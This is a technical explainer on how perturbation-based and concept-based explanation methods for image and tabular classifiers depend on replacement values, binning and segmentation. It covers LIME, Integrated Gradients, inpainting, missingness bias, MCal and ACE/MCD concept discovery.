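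A bright green patch may confuse the classifier, so a large error does not prove that the colour removes information well. When some segments are still visible, the experiment cannot separate confusion from loss of information. The evidence against the mean colour is clearest when every segment is hidden, because the classifier can then recognise the class only from the mean-coloured patches.

The choice among the other colours can still affect the explanation, despite their similar results, because two colours can lower the probability equally on average but rank the segments differently. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran LIME with eight replacement colours on ResNet-50, a standard image network. They compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours and found that the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. Some of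 the disagreement may come from LIME's random choice of masks.

### Why the mean colour fails on small segments

Small segments are hard to hide with their mean colour because they already resemble it. Suppose a segment covers a dog's ear, half of it dark (brightness 40) and half pale (brightness 200). The mean is 120, so filling the segment with it changes every pixel by 80. If the two halves are separate segments, their means are 40 and 200, and filling each with its own mean changes nothing. Larger segments have the same problem if they are uniform, as blurred backgrounds in portraits often are.

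A result from Garreau and Mardaoui makes this more precise. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, they worked out the weight that LIME gives to segment j when it uses many masks:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - r_u).$$

Here J_j is the set of pixels in segment j, λ_u is the classifier's coefficient for pixel u, x_u is the pixel's value and r_u is its replacement. A segment gets no weight if its replacement matches the original, however large the coefficients are.

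When LIME replaces a segment with its mean colour, the segment's weight can be zero even if the segment is not uniform. A linear classifier with the same coefficient for every pixel in the segment responds only to the segment's total brightness. Replacing each pixel with the mean leaves that total unchanged, so the weight is zero. If LIME uses black instead, the weight is the coefficient times the total brightness, so it is large for snow and small for a dark coat. LIME with mean colours can therefore detect that a classifier uses the pattern within a segment, but not that a linear classifier uses the segment's overall brightness or colour.

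### Did LIME really find the snow behind the wolf?

The best-known LIME explanation concerns a classifier of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

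Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, but a second look alone seems unlikely to account for such a large change.

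Sokol and Flach doubt the explanations in this study. When LIME replaces a segment of snow with its mean colour, the off-white patch still looks like snow. In their own husky photograph, the two lower corners hardly change. The classifier's prediction would probably stay the same, so LIME would not give the snow a high weight.

This is an inference from how the method behaves, and Sokol and Flach did not repeat the study. It also assumes that Ribeiro and colleagues used mean colours. LIME's software uses them by default, but the original paper describes absent superpixels as "grayed out", which suggests one fixed grey. Mid-grey is much darker than snow, so hiding the snow with it could well have changed the prediction.

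The expected error also cannot explain the published result, because using mean colours would make LIME miss snow, whereas the explanations in the study highlighted it. Those explanations were correct, since the choice of training photographs and the test on 60 more had already shown that the classifier relied on snow or a light background.

The doubt matters more for people who use LIME on a classifier they know nothing about. If the classifier depends on snow and LIME fills removed parts with their mean colour, the explanation may highlight the animal and make the classifier seem trustworthy. Repeating the original study with grey, mean-colour and black fills would show how serious the problem is and would take little computing.

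### The link with Integrated Gradients

Other explainers need a replacement too. In Integrated Gradients, which scores individual pixels, the starting image plays this role. Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's weight for a segment is approximately the sum of these pixel scores over the segment, provided that the starting image is LIME's replacement image:

$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (x_u - r_u) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + a\,(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_u}\, da.$$

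The integral is the average sensitivity of the output f to pixel u along the path from the replacement image r to the real image x. It takes the place of the fixed coefficient λ_u in the formula for linear classifiers.

The approximation assumes that the classifier is smooth enough for a linear function to describe it between the two images, and that LIME uses so many masks that random error and the penalty in its regression hardly matter. The approximation fails for a random forest, whose output changes only in jumps. Its sensitivity to small changes is zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives every pixel a score of zero, but LIME can still detect that hiding a segment changes the output.

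Garreau and Mardaoui tested the link on neural networks by comparing the five highest-ranked superpixels from the two methods, using 1,000 images for each network. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is 0.43 when two lists of five share three superpixels and about 0.05 for random lists. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection, the average coefficient was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but 0.71 for a network with 12 layers. On ordinary photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for Inception v3. So the two methods are clearly related in large networks, but their weights differed considerably, and one method cannot replace the other.

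Switching from LIME to Integrated Gradients therefore does not avoid the choice of a replacement, which is why XRAI uses two starting images.

### Replacements that look more natural

Mean-coloured or black patches rarely occur in photographs, so few appear in a classifier's training data. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) argue that LIME's altered copies should resemble real images. Ideally, the replacement for a removed segment would be a random draw from everything that could plausibly appear there. Since nobody can sample from all real images, they instead altered the segments with blur, noise or a change of contrast, which are all common in photographs.

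Kleinlein and colleagues also changed how LIME weights the copies. LIME normally counts how many segments are hidden, so a copy without a patch of sky gets the same weight as a copy without the dog's face. They instead used MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look to people.

The test used a vision transformer to classify 25 reference images from the TID2008 collection and distorted versions of each. It measured the squared difference between the explanations for the clean and distorted versions at every pixel. On average, the explanations were always closer with MS-SSIM than with LIME's usual weights. Changing the replacement for removed segments helped less consistently. With LIME's usual weights, a replacement that matched the distortion, such as blur for a blurred image, worked at least as well as the alternatives, but matching gave no such advantage with MS-SSIM.

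Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, had earlier tested similarity measures of this kind on Inception v3, using ordinary photographs and 19 kinds of distortion. The average difference between explanations fell from 1,181 with LIME's usual weights to 739 with MS-SSIM, although it varied widely between images.

Both studies measure stability, and a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Explanations with small weights also score better on their measure, because two sets of numbers close to zero cannot differ by much. Slight blur could easily shrink all the weights, since a dog's face blurred over three by three pixels is still recognisable and the model's output hardly changes.

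Sokol and Flach suggest replacing the segment with another object, as Yang and Kim did in a 2019 benchmark of explanation methods, or inpainting it. Both methods remove more while keeping the image plausible. They work best if each segment is a complete object, since it is hard to find a sensible replacement for half an ear and some snow. A new object also affects the prediction. If a cat replaces the husky, the score explains the "husky" prediction only in comparison with that cat, and a different cat might give a different score.

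### The case against inpainting

A good inpainting program leaves no patches or outlines, but it is a second model, and the explanation depends on what that model has learned. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem in *Back to the Baseline* with the husky and wolf example. If a classifier relies on snow and an explainer hides part of the snow, the inpainting program will paint snow back in. If the explainer hides the animal, the program will fill the gap with more snow, adding to the evidence the classifier uses. They argue that inpainting is suitable only if the classifier does not rely on the background, which is often what the user is trying to find out.

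Medical images could have the same problem. A program trained on healthy brain scans would replace a hidden tumour with healthy tissue, while one trained on scans of patients might paint in another tumour. The tumour would get a high score with the first program and a low score with the second, even though the classifier is the same.

One argument for inpainting is that it fits SHAP's view of an absent feature as one whose value is unknown. If a photograph shows snow on both sides of a gap, the gap probably contained snow too, so that piece of snow gives the classifier little information beyond what the rest of the picture provides. A score near zero correctly measures what the piece adds given everything around it, but is a poor guide to whether the classifier relies on snow. Even to measure what the piece adds, an explainer should average over several inpainted pictures, because each is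 only one guess at what the gap contained.

### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement that removes information but keeps the image similar to those the classifier was trained on. They measured removal by how far the classifier's raw class scores shrank as the replacement covered more of the image, and similarity by comparing the image's features inside the network with those of the closest training image. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures, and those that removed more information made the image less similar to the training images.

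They also tested whether any replacement is neutral. If a replacement is neutral, the classifier should not favour any class when the whole image is filled with it. For most of the replacements, the classifier still predicted some class with confidence. A plain grey rectangle that looks empty to a person may therefore still push the classifier towards a particular class.

The choice of replacement also affects comparisons between explanation methods. The common Deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the class score falls. Picard and colleagues ran it on more than 15 methods using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the methods' ranking changed with the replacement. They proved that this can happen even with a linear classifier. If black replaces a pixel, the output changes by the coefficient times the pixel's value, so the best methods rank pixels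 by that product. If the test adds random noise instead, the average change depends only on the coefficient, so different methods do best.

The reverse test, Insertion, starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues used a test of this type, starting from a blurred image, and found XRAI and Grad-CAM about equally good at identifying what the classifier needs. That result may partly reflect how the classifiers handle blurred images.

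Picard and colleagues propose a separate replacement for each classifier. They adjust an image until the activity in the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible, so the last layer receives almost no information. This replacement achieved a better balance on their two measures. But some of that success was guaranteed, because one of the measures is the size of the class scores, and they designed the replacement to suppress the features from which the network computes those scores. The method also requires access to the network's internals.

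Someone who has only an ordinary classifier and LIME would be sensible to repeat the explanation with black, white and blurred replacements. If a segment ranks high with all three, its importance probably does not depend on which replacement is used. If the rankings disagree, none of them should be used alone.

### Vision transformers can leave patches out

Some classifiers make it possible to remove part of an image without replacing it. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a token that also records the patch's position. The network can process any number of tokens, so an explainer can remove patches by dropping their tokens, much as it would delete words from a sentence.

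Jain and colleagues compared this with painting patches black in ResNet-50, which can only process a complete image. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a flatworm correctly, but with some patches blacked out it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. Across a sample of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking out half of the patches shifted the predictions towards a few classes such as mazes, crosswords and cartons. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

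The vision transformer showed almost no such shift when they dropped the tokens. Its prediction stayed the same for much longer as they removed patches, and when it did change, the new class was usually related to the original (for example, a sea slug instead of a flatworm).

They then checked whether LIME's explanations were better than chance by removing the top-ranked patches and counting how many predictions changed. For ResNet-50, LIME's ranking did no better than a random one, because the black patches changed the predictions wherever they were. For the vision transformer, removing patches in the order given by LIME's explanation of that model changed the predictions fastest, followed by the order from an explanation of a second transformer trained from a different random start. Removing patches in random order had little effect. This is good evidence that the removal rule can determine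 whether an explanation contains any information.

Dropping tokens works only for transformers, and only if the user can change how the network processes its input. The patches also form a fixed grid, so an explainer that uses segments with curved outlines needs a rule for patches that lie partly inside a segment. If the transformer was trained on complete images, inputs with missing tokens also differ from its training data, though it may still handle them well.

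Jain and colleagues tried retraining other networks with half of the image patches blacked out. LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 were then clearly better than random ones. But as with the fake-face detector, these explanations describe the retrained classifier rather than the original.

### Correcting the output instead of the image

A vision transformer loses its advantage if the explainer paints patches black instead of dropping them. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan in which a transformer correctly detected a tumour. When they blacked out only patches that did not contain the tumour, the answer changed to "healthy". An explainer would wrongly count those patches as evidence of a tumour. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that dishonest developers could exploit how models react to such artificial inputs to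 build a model whose explanations conceal its use of race or gender.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves both the image and the classifier as they are and corrects the output. If z is the list of raw class scores for an image with missing patches, MCal replaces it with

$$z' = Wz + b.$$

MCal fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for the incomplete image matches the classifier's prediction for the full one. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each fraction of missing patches, because the bias depends on how much is missing. MCal needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works for models that users can access only over the internet. On the brain scans, it improved the sufficiency of both LIME and SHAP rankings, meaning that the top-ranked patches alone preserved more of the original confidence.

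That improvement is hard to interpret. MCal learns to reproduce the full image's prediction even when the missing patches contain the tumour, when the classifier ought to change its answer. The correction also depends only on the class scores, so MCal treats two incomplete scans with the same scores identically, even if the tumour is visible in one and hidden in the other. MCal's training rewards keeping the original answer on incomplete images, and sufficiency measures much the same thing, so the sufficiency score could improve without the ranking becoming more faithful. A better test would check whether the corrected classifier still changes its answer when only the tumour is missing.

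## When should measured quantities be grouped into categories?

When the data is a table of records, an explanation can often use the measurements as they are, because readers already understand a value such as "70 g of sugar per 100 g". But people often think in categories, and Sokol and Flach suggest that "high sugar content" may be closer to how they reason about food. Grouping measurements into ranges can make an explanation easier to follow, but it discards detail, and the choice of ranges can change which measurements seem important.

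Ranges also help an explainer define when a measurement counts as absent. Most models need a value in every column, so the explainer cannot delete the sugar content as it would delete a word. If the unit is "exactly 70 g", every other value counts as absent, and a product with 69 g is coded like one with no sugar. If the unit is "40 to 80 g", 69 g counts as present.

### What makes a measurement easy to understand

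Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that a model is only as interpretable as its features. They base this on their work in five fields, including child welfare, where social workers used a model that rated reports of possible abuse from 1 to 20. The model was a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds, with more than 400 features. Most of the social workers' confusion came from features such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

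Such wording comes from one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with a yes-or-no column for each possible value. This encoding can also make explanations repetitive. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) give the example of an explanation that attributes a non-smoker's low risk of lung cancer both to "smoker = no" being true and to "smoker = yes" being false. They add up the scores of such columns to get one score for the feature.

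Zytek and colleagues list several properties that a feature may need. A readable feature contains no unfamiliar codes, and a human-worded one uses the words its users would use. An understandable feature refers to something people can reason about, such as age. The logarithm of humidity usually does not qualify. A meaningful feature is one that users have reason to connect with the outcome. The social workers understood "parents missing date of birth", for example, but could not see why it should lower a child's risk.

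They recommend grouping numbers by "semantic binning", which divides a scale where people already make distinctions. The social workers often relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager. An ecologist would probably learn more from "subalpine" than from "2,525 to 3,192 metres", a range produced by dividing elevations into equal intervals.

But grouping does not suit everyone. Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians on predicting complications after heart surgery and found that summaries such as mean pulse were often less useful than the original signal. These lessons come from projects with users, not from experiments that compared the same explanation with and without ranges.

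### From a measurement to a one or a zero

Binning means dividing a scale into ranges. LIME's standard version for tables uses four bins per column, each containing about a quarter of the training data. It then records only whether a value falls in the same bin as the case being explained (1) or not (0).

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a product is unhealthy from its sugar content alone. We want to explain its prediction for a product with 70 g of sugar and a medium amount of salt. The table shows the classifier's output in each of nine regions, followed by the binary code for sugar and salt.

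| | Sugar below 40 g | Sugar 40 to 80 g | Sugar above 80 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| High salt | 0.1, coded (0, 0) | 0.5, coded (1, 0) | 0.9, coded (0, 0) |
| Medium salt | 0.1, coded (0, 1) | 0.5, coded (1, 1) | 0.9, coded (0, 1) |
| Low salt | 0.1, coded (0, 0) | 0.5, coded (1, 0) | 0.9, coded (0, 0) |

The bins separate the three levels of sugar correctly, but the binary code merges the lowest level with the highest. If each region contains one data point, the average output is 0.5 inside the product's sugar range and 0.5 outside it. A linear surrogate model therefore gives sugar a weight of zero, although the classifier uses only sugar. The zero is correct in the sense that having 40 to 80 g makes no difference on average compared with all other amounts. But it would mislead a manufacturer who wanted to know whether to use less sugar.

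### Why the number and position of bins matter

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to the model's coefficients, and that columns the model doesn't use get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. However, the size of a weight still depends on the bins.

Suppose a model's score rises by 0.01 for every gram of sugar, and LIME's altered copies are spread evenly between 0 and 100 g. The weight for sugar is then 0.01 times the difference between the average sugar content inside the product's bin and the average outside it. With four equal bins, a product with 55 g falls between 50 and 75 g, where the average is 62.5 g, compared with 45.8 g elsewhere, so the weight for sugar is 0.17. With five equal bins, the same product falls between 40 and 60 g, and the weight is zero because the average is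 50 g both inside and outside the bin.

A small change in the product can also have a large effect on the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls in, so it stays the same within a bin but can change completely at a boundary. With four bins, 74 g gets the same weight of 0.17 as 55 g, but 76 g falls in the top bin and gets 0.50. The model's scores for the 74 g and 76 g products differ by only 0.02.

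KernelSHAP avoids these problems because it does not use bins. It can attribute part of a prediction to the sugar content as a whole, but the explanation then does not name a range.

### Why the way back needs random sampling

To query the model, an explainer has to turn binary codes back into complete records. Unlike the code for a text or an image, a table's code fits many different records. In the example, the code (0, 1) could mean a product with 5 g of sugar, for which the classifier would output 0.1, or one with 95 g, for which it would output 0.9. Even a 1 could stand for any amount from 40 to 80 g.

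To fill each column of an altered copy, LIME picks a bin at random and then draws a value from a normal distribution fitted to the training data in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. Explanations of the same case can therefore vary from run to run. With four equally likely bins per column, a copy has a one-in-four chance of keeping the case's bin in any given column, and in a table with ten columns, only about one copy in a million keeps all ten. LIME compensates by giving more weight to copies that share more bins with the case.

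Sokol and colleagues recommend sampling the measurements first and binning them afterwards. The explainer then has both the measurements and the binary code for every sampled record, so it never has to convert a code back into measurements. But this requires a sampling method designed to stay close to the case being explained while still finding records that the model treats differently. Sampling is still random, so repeated runs match exactly only if they use the same random seed. The binary code also still merges different measurements, such as 5 g and 95 g, which are both coded as zero.

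### The weights depend on how many data points each region has

Sokol and Flach worked out the weights that ordinary least squares gives to two binary features. Let w₁₁ be the number of data points that share both of the case's bins, w₁₀ the number that share only its bin for the first feature, w₀₁ the number that share only its bin for the second, and N the number of all data points. The model's average output is ȳ over all points, ȳ₁ over the points in the case's bin for the first feature, and ȳ₂ over those in its bin for the second. The intercept θ₀ and the two weights are then

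$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta_0\\ \theta_1\\ \theta_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \frac{w_{11}+w_{10}}{N} & \frac{w_{11}+w_{01}}{N}\\ 1 & 1 & a\\ 1 & b & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix}\bar y\\ \bar y_1\\ \bar y_2\end{pmatrix},$$

$$a = \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{10}}, \qquad b = \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{01}}.$$

The number a is the share of points in the first bin that are also in the second, and b is the reverse. Without an intercept, only two equations remain:

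$$\theta_1 + a\,\theta_2 = \bar y_1, \qquad b\,\theta_1 + \theta_2 = \bar y_2.$$

They require the surrogate's average prediction in each bin to equal the model's. Their solution is

$$\theta_1 = \frac{\bar y_1 - a\,\bar y_2}{1-ab}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{\bar y_2 - b\,\bar y_1}{1-ab}.$$

In one of Sokol and Flach's examples, four points share both bins, four share only the first and eight share only the second, so a is 1/2 and b is 1/3. Using invented outputs, suppose the model returns 0.8 for points in both bins, 1.0 for points only in the first and 0.5 for points only in the second. The average output is then 0.9 for all points in the first bin and 0.6 for all points in the second. The first weight is (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ 5/6 = 0.72, and the second is (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 5/6 = 0.36.

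In the next table, the model's output in each region stays the same and only the number of points changes.

| Points in both bins | Only in the first | Only in the second | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 48 | 4 | 48 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The first feature seems twice as important as the second in the first row, but slightly less important in the last. A reader who saw only the weights might think the model had changed.

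The surrogate's weights change because no two weights can reproduce all three outputs. The outputs for the separate bins add up to 1.5, but the model returns 0.8 for points in both. Least squares keeps the error small where there are many points. If the output for both bins had been 1.5, the surrogate's weights would have been 1.0 and 0.5 in every row. LIME gives nearby copies more weight, which has the same effect as adding points, so changing how quickly the copies' weights fall with distance can also change the explanation.

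Points outside both bins do not affect the weights here, because a surrogate without an intercept always predicts zero for them. But LIME fits an intercept, so such points do affect its weights.

Sokol and Flach warn that someone could use this to manipulate an explanation by choosing which data points to include. They also show that good bins may make little difference after the binary step. In their example, one set of bins ignores the boundary between the model's two answers and the other follows it. Adding six points to the second set makes the counts 5, 5 and 10 instead of 4, 4 and 8, so a and b are the same for both sets. If the average outputs also match, the explanations are identical. They conclude that using more than three bins per feature may not help with this binary code, because the boundaries around the explained case matter most.

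### Do decision trees make better bins than quartiles?

LIME's quartile bins depend only on how the data are distributed. A model might change its answer at 62 g of sugar while the nearest quartile boundary is at 50 g, so one bin would contain products that the model treats differently. Sokol and Flach propose choosing boundaries according to the model's predictions instead. A decision tree does this automatically by repeatedly splitting the data so that the predictions on each side are more alike.

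They measure how well a region separates the predictions by its impurity. If a share p(c) of the points in region H has class c, the Gini impurity is

$$L(H) = \sum_c p(c)\,\big(1-p(c)\big).$$

A region where all points have the same class scores 0, a region with nine points of one class and one of another scores 0.18, and an even split between two classes scores 0.5. For numerical predictions, the score is the average squared distance from the region's mean. The score for a set of regions is the average of their scores, weighted by the number of points in each.

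The comparison covered two classification datasets, on wine and breast cancer, and two datasets with numerical outcomes, on Boston house prices and diabetes. The trees reached a similar or better score with fewer regions than the quartile bins. For the datasets with numerical outcomes, the table shows how many regions the trees needed to beat quartile bins, before the binary step. The "nearby" columns refer to records no farther away than 30% of the largest distance between any two records.

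| Dataset | Quartile regions, all data | Tree regions, all data | Quartile regions, nearby data (maximum) | Tree regions, nearby data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 441 | 80 | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | 428 | 224 | 245 | 112 |

The trees needed less than a fifth as many regions as quartiles did for house prices, but about half as many for diabetes. The datasets contain only 506 neighbourhoods and 442 patients, so most quartile regions must contain a single record, which has no impurity by definition. A tree with 224 regions for 442 patients is not much better, since it has about two patients per region, and neither set of regions would give a doctor useful categories.

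The trees also had an advantage by design, because tree fitting selects splits that reduce impurity, while quartile binning doesn't use the outcomes. Sokol and Flach scored the regions on the same data they had used to fit the trees, so some of the advantage might disappear on new data.

Another limitation is that Sokol and Flach used the true outcomes in the datasets instead of a model's predictions, which they say does not affect the experiment's validity. The experiment does show that trees can follow a complicated pattern of labels. But two similar houses may sell for different prices because of something the dataset does not record, whereas a model's predictions depend only on the recorded measurements. Trees might need far fewer regions to follow a simple model, so the experiment does not show how much they would improve the explanation of an actual classifier.

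Using a tree's regions also removes the need for the binary code. In the sugar example, a tree with three leaves would keep the outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 separate. Its leaves can serve as both the representation and the surrogate.

### The model's thresholds or the reader's?

Bins that follow the model can differ from bins that people already use. Suppose a model raises a patient's estimated risk from 0.2 to 0.8 when body temperature reaches 37.4 °C, but the hospital counts only 38 °C and above as a fever. The hospital's "no fever" category then combines patients whose estimated risk is low with patients whose estimated risk is high, such as one at 37.6 °C, so a score for "no fever" would hide the model's threshold. A bin starting at 37.4 °C would reveal it, and the doctor might want to know that the estimate jumps at a temperature the hospital does not treat as a fever.

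Familiar thresholds have the advantage of staying the same for every case. Sokol and Flach recommend separate bins for each explained case, because no single set fits the model equally well everywhere. But if the boundary is 37.4 °C for one patient and 37.7 °C for the next, a doctor cannot easily compare the two explanations. The social workers' age groups would also have been less useful if "toddler" had meant different ages for different children.

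A developer can also hide what a model does by choosing the ranges. Hwang and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year. They kept the classifier fixed and sorted ages into 12 equal ranges, replacing each age with the median of its range before calculating SHAP values. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. In a separate experiment, age's rank changed by up to 20 places, but they trained a new classifier for each set of ranges, so some of the change may reflect real differences between the classifiers.

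They also had a program search for age ranges that made age look as unimportant as possible for the fixed classifier. The SHAP values still had to add up to the classifier's original yes-or-no answer at least as often as with equal ranges. They did so for 88.6% of people with two ranges and 94.6% with seven. The ranges found by the search mostly made age look less important than equal ranges did. In another dataset, on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero, while 98% of the explanations still matched the classifier's answer. Agreement with the classifier's answers therefore doesn't prove that the categories are fair.

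Familiar categories can also hide a feature's effect. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could conceal the effect of race within a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". They also warn that any explanation not expressed in the model's own features may be less faithful to the model.

Sokol and Flach want bins to be both uniform in the model's predictions and meaningful to the people who use them. A reasonable approach is to start with thresholds the reader already uses and check how much the predictions vary within each bin. If half of the "no fever" patients get a predicted risk of 0.2 and half get 0.8, the variance is 0.09, compared with zero if they all got the same prediction. The explainer could then split the category at 37.4 °C and call the upper part "slightly raised temperature". If the predictions hardly vary within any of the familiar bins, moving the boundaries would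 gain little.

An auditor should choose the category ranges independently of the developer, or repeat the explanation with several sets of ranges. For readers who work with the measurement every day, the explanation can leave it ungrouped or show the value next to the category, as in "no fever (37.6 °C)".

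## Can concepts that recur across many inputs be found automatically?

LIME explains each photograph separately, so a hundred photographs of huskies produce a hundred lists of segments. Segment 3 might be an ear in one photograph and a patch of snow in the next. To find out whether the classifier generally relies on snow, someone has to decide which segments in different photographs show the same thing. People can do this by eye, but in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) warn that people tend to find what they expect. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment in which people who saw identical explanations confidently drew opposite conclusions.

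Automatic methods look for recurring patterns inside the model instead. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, which presents a software library for explaining language models, divide the work into four steps:

1. Run many inputs through part of the model and record its activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for each input.
2. Group similar activations, or split them into components that many inputs share. Each group or component is a candidate concept.
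3. Name each candidate, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.
4. Estimate how much each concept contributes to the model's predictions.

Concepts that recur across inputs can reveal faults that explanations of single inputs miss. Poché and colleagues describe a developer whose emotion classifier makes mistakes even though the highlighted words look plausible. From the concepts, the developer suspects that the classifier does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and then discovers that two data sources number the emotions differently.

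### ACE: grouping pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds concepts for one class of images at a time. They used 50 photographs per class and ran SLIC on each photograph three times, to get about 15, 50 and 80 segments. The small segments capture textures, and the large ones parts or whole objects.

ACE enlarges every segment to the size of a full image, passes it through the network and records the activations in a late layer. It then groups segments with similar activations and discards those that fit no group well. Asphalt appears in most photographs of police vans, so it forms a group, but a patch of grass from a single photograph does not. Finally, ACE ranks the groups with TCAV, which measures how often shifting an image's activations towards a concept raises the score for the class.

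Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of the Inception v3 classifier. For police vans, the "Police" lettering was important but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 basketball training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

They also pasted examples of each class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier recognised more than 80% of these collages. For example, it classified a few patches of zebra skin as "zebra", so it does not need the animal's shape to give that answer.

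Thirty people took part in tests of whether the concepts made sense. In one test, they picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. In another, they saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym.

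The first two tests were easy because ACE had already grouped similar segments and removed the outliers. Naming the concepts was harder. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", a difference that matters to a developer who wants to know whether the classifier needs a face in the image. ACE also did much worse in the ConEx study, where people had to distinguish between its concepts for the same class.

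Vielhaben and colleagues criticise several of ACE's steps. The superpixels do not depend on the model, so they may not match anything the model uses. ACE enlarges segments, which can distort their proportions and hides their original size. It then fills the space around each segment with an average colour, which makes the image unlike a real photograph. ACE also discards segments and groups without measuring how much information is lost.

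### Completeness: how much do the concepts cover?

Vielhaben and colleagues designed MCD (Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery) to measure that loss. It works on the last layer before the class scores, where many image classifiers only average and add. ResNet-50, for example, describes each position in a coarse grid over the photograph by 2,048 numbers, and averages these over the grid to get one vector φ. The raw score for a class is

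$$\phi \cdot w + b,$$

where w is the class's list of weights and b is a constant.

MCD collects the vectors from many grid positions and groups together those that can be written as combinations of a few others in the same group. It then finds the main directions of each group's vectors. An MCD concept consists of all combinations of these directions, whereas most earlier methods allowed only one direction per concept.

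MCD can split the vector of any photograph into one part for each concept and a leftover part that lies outside all of them. The contributions to the score then add up exactly:

$$\phi \cdot w = \sum_{l} \phi_l \cdot w + \phi_\perp \cdot w.$$

This is similar to local accuracy for Shapley values, but it is a weak guarantee. The leftover part absorbs whatever the concepts miss, so the sum would be exact even for meaningless concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also calculate a completeness score for each class:

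$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w_\perp|^2}{|w|^2},$$

where w⊥ is the part of the class's weights that lies outside all the concepts. A score of 1 means that the concepts cover everything the class score depends on.

Suppose a layer has three features, and two concepts cover the first and the second. If the weights are (3, 2, −1), completeness is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. A photograph with the vector (2, 1, 3) gets 6 points from the first concept, 2 from the second and −3 from the leftover third feature. So concepts that are 93% complete for the class can still miss a feature that matters a great deal in one photograph.

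Vielhaben and colleagues used enough concepts in their experiments to reach a completeness of 0.5. About 1,024 random directions out of 2,048 would reach the same completeness, so that level is informative only if the concepts use far fewer directions in total. For one photograph of a police van, MCD found five concepts, which the researchers interpreted as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most to the score, and only the leftover part, mainly background, lowered it.

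### Making the concepts easier to recognise

MCD's concepts are closely tied to the classifier's calculations, but people find them hard to understand. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* attributes this to the coarse grid of positions in the classifier's last layer. In ResNet-50, this grid is only seven positions wide for a photograph 224 pixels wide, so each position covers about 32 pixels. MCD enlarges the grid into a heatmap, whose blocks may cut across an object or combine part of it with the background. The concepts for one class also tend to look alike.

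The paper's method, HU-MCD, keeps MCD's calculations but uses SAM to choose the image regions. The researchers ran SAM on 400 photographs per class, used its finest segmentation and ignored segments smaller than 1% of the image. They set the number of groups to the average number of segments per photograph.

To process a segment, HU-MCD also passes a mask through the network along with the image and ignores activations that come only from areas the mask hides, instead of enlarging the segment and painting over its surroundings. This resembles dropping tokens in a vision transformer, but it works for convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels layer by layer.

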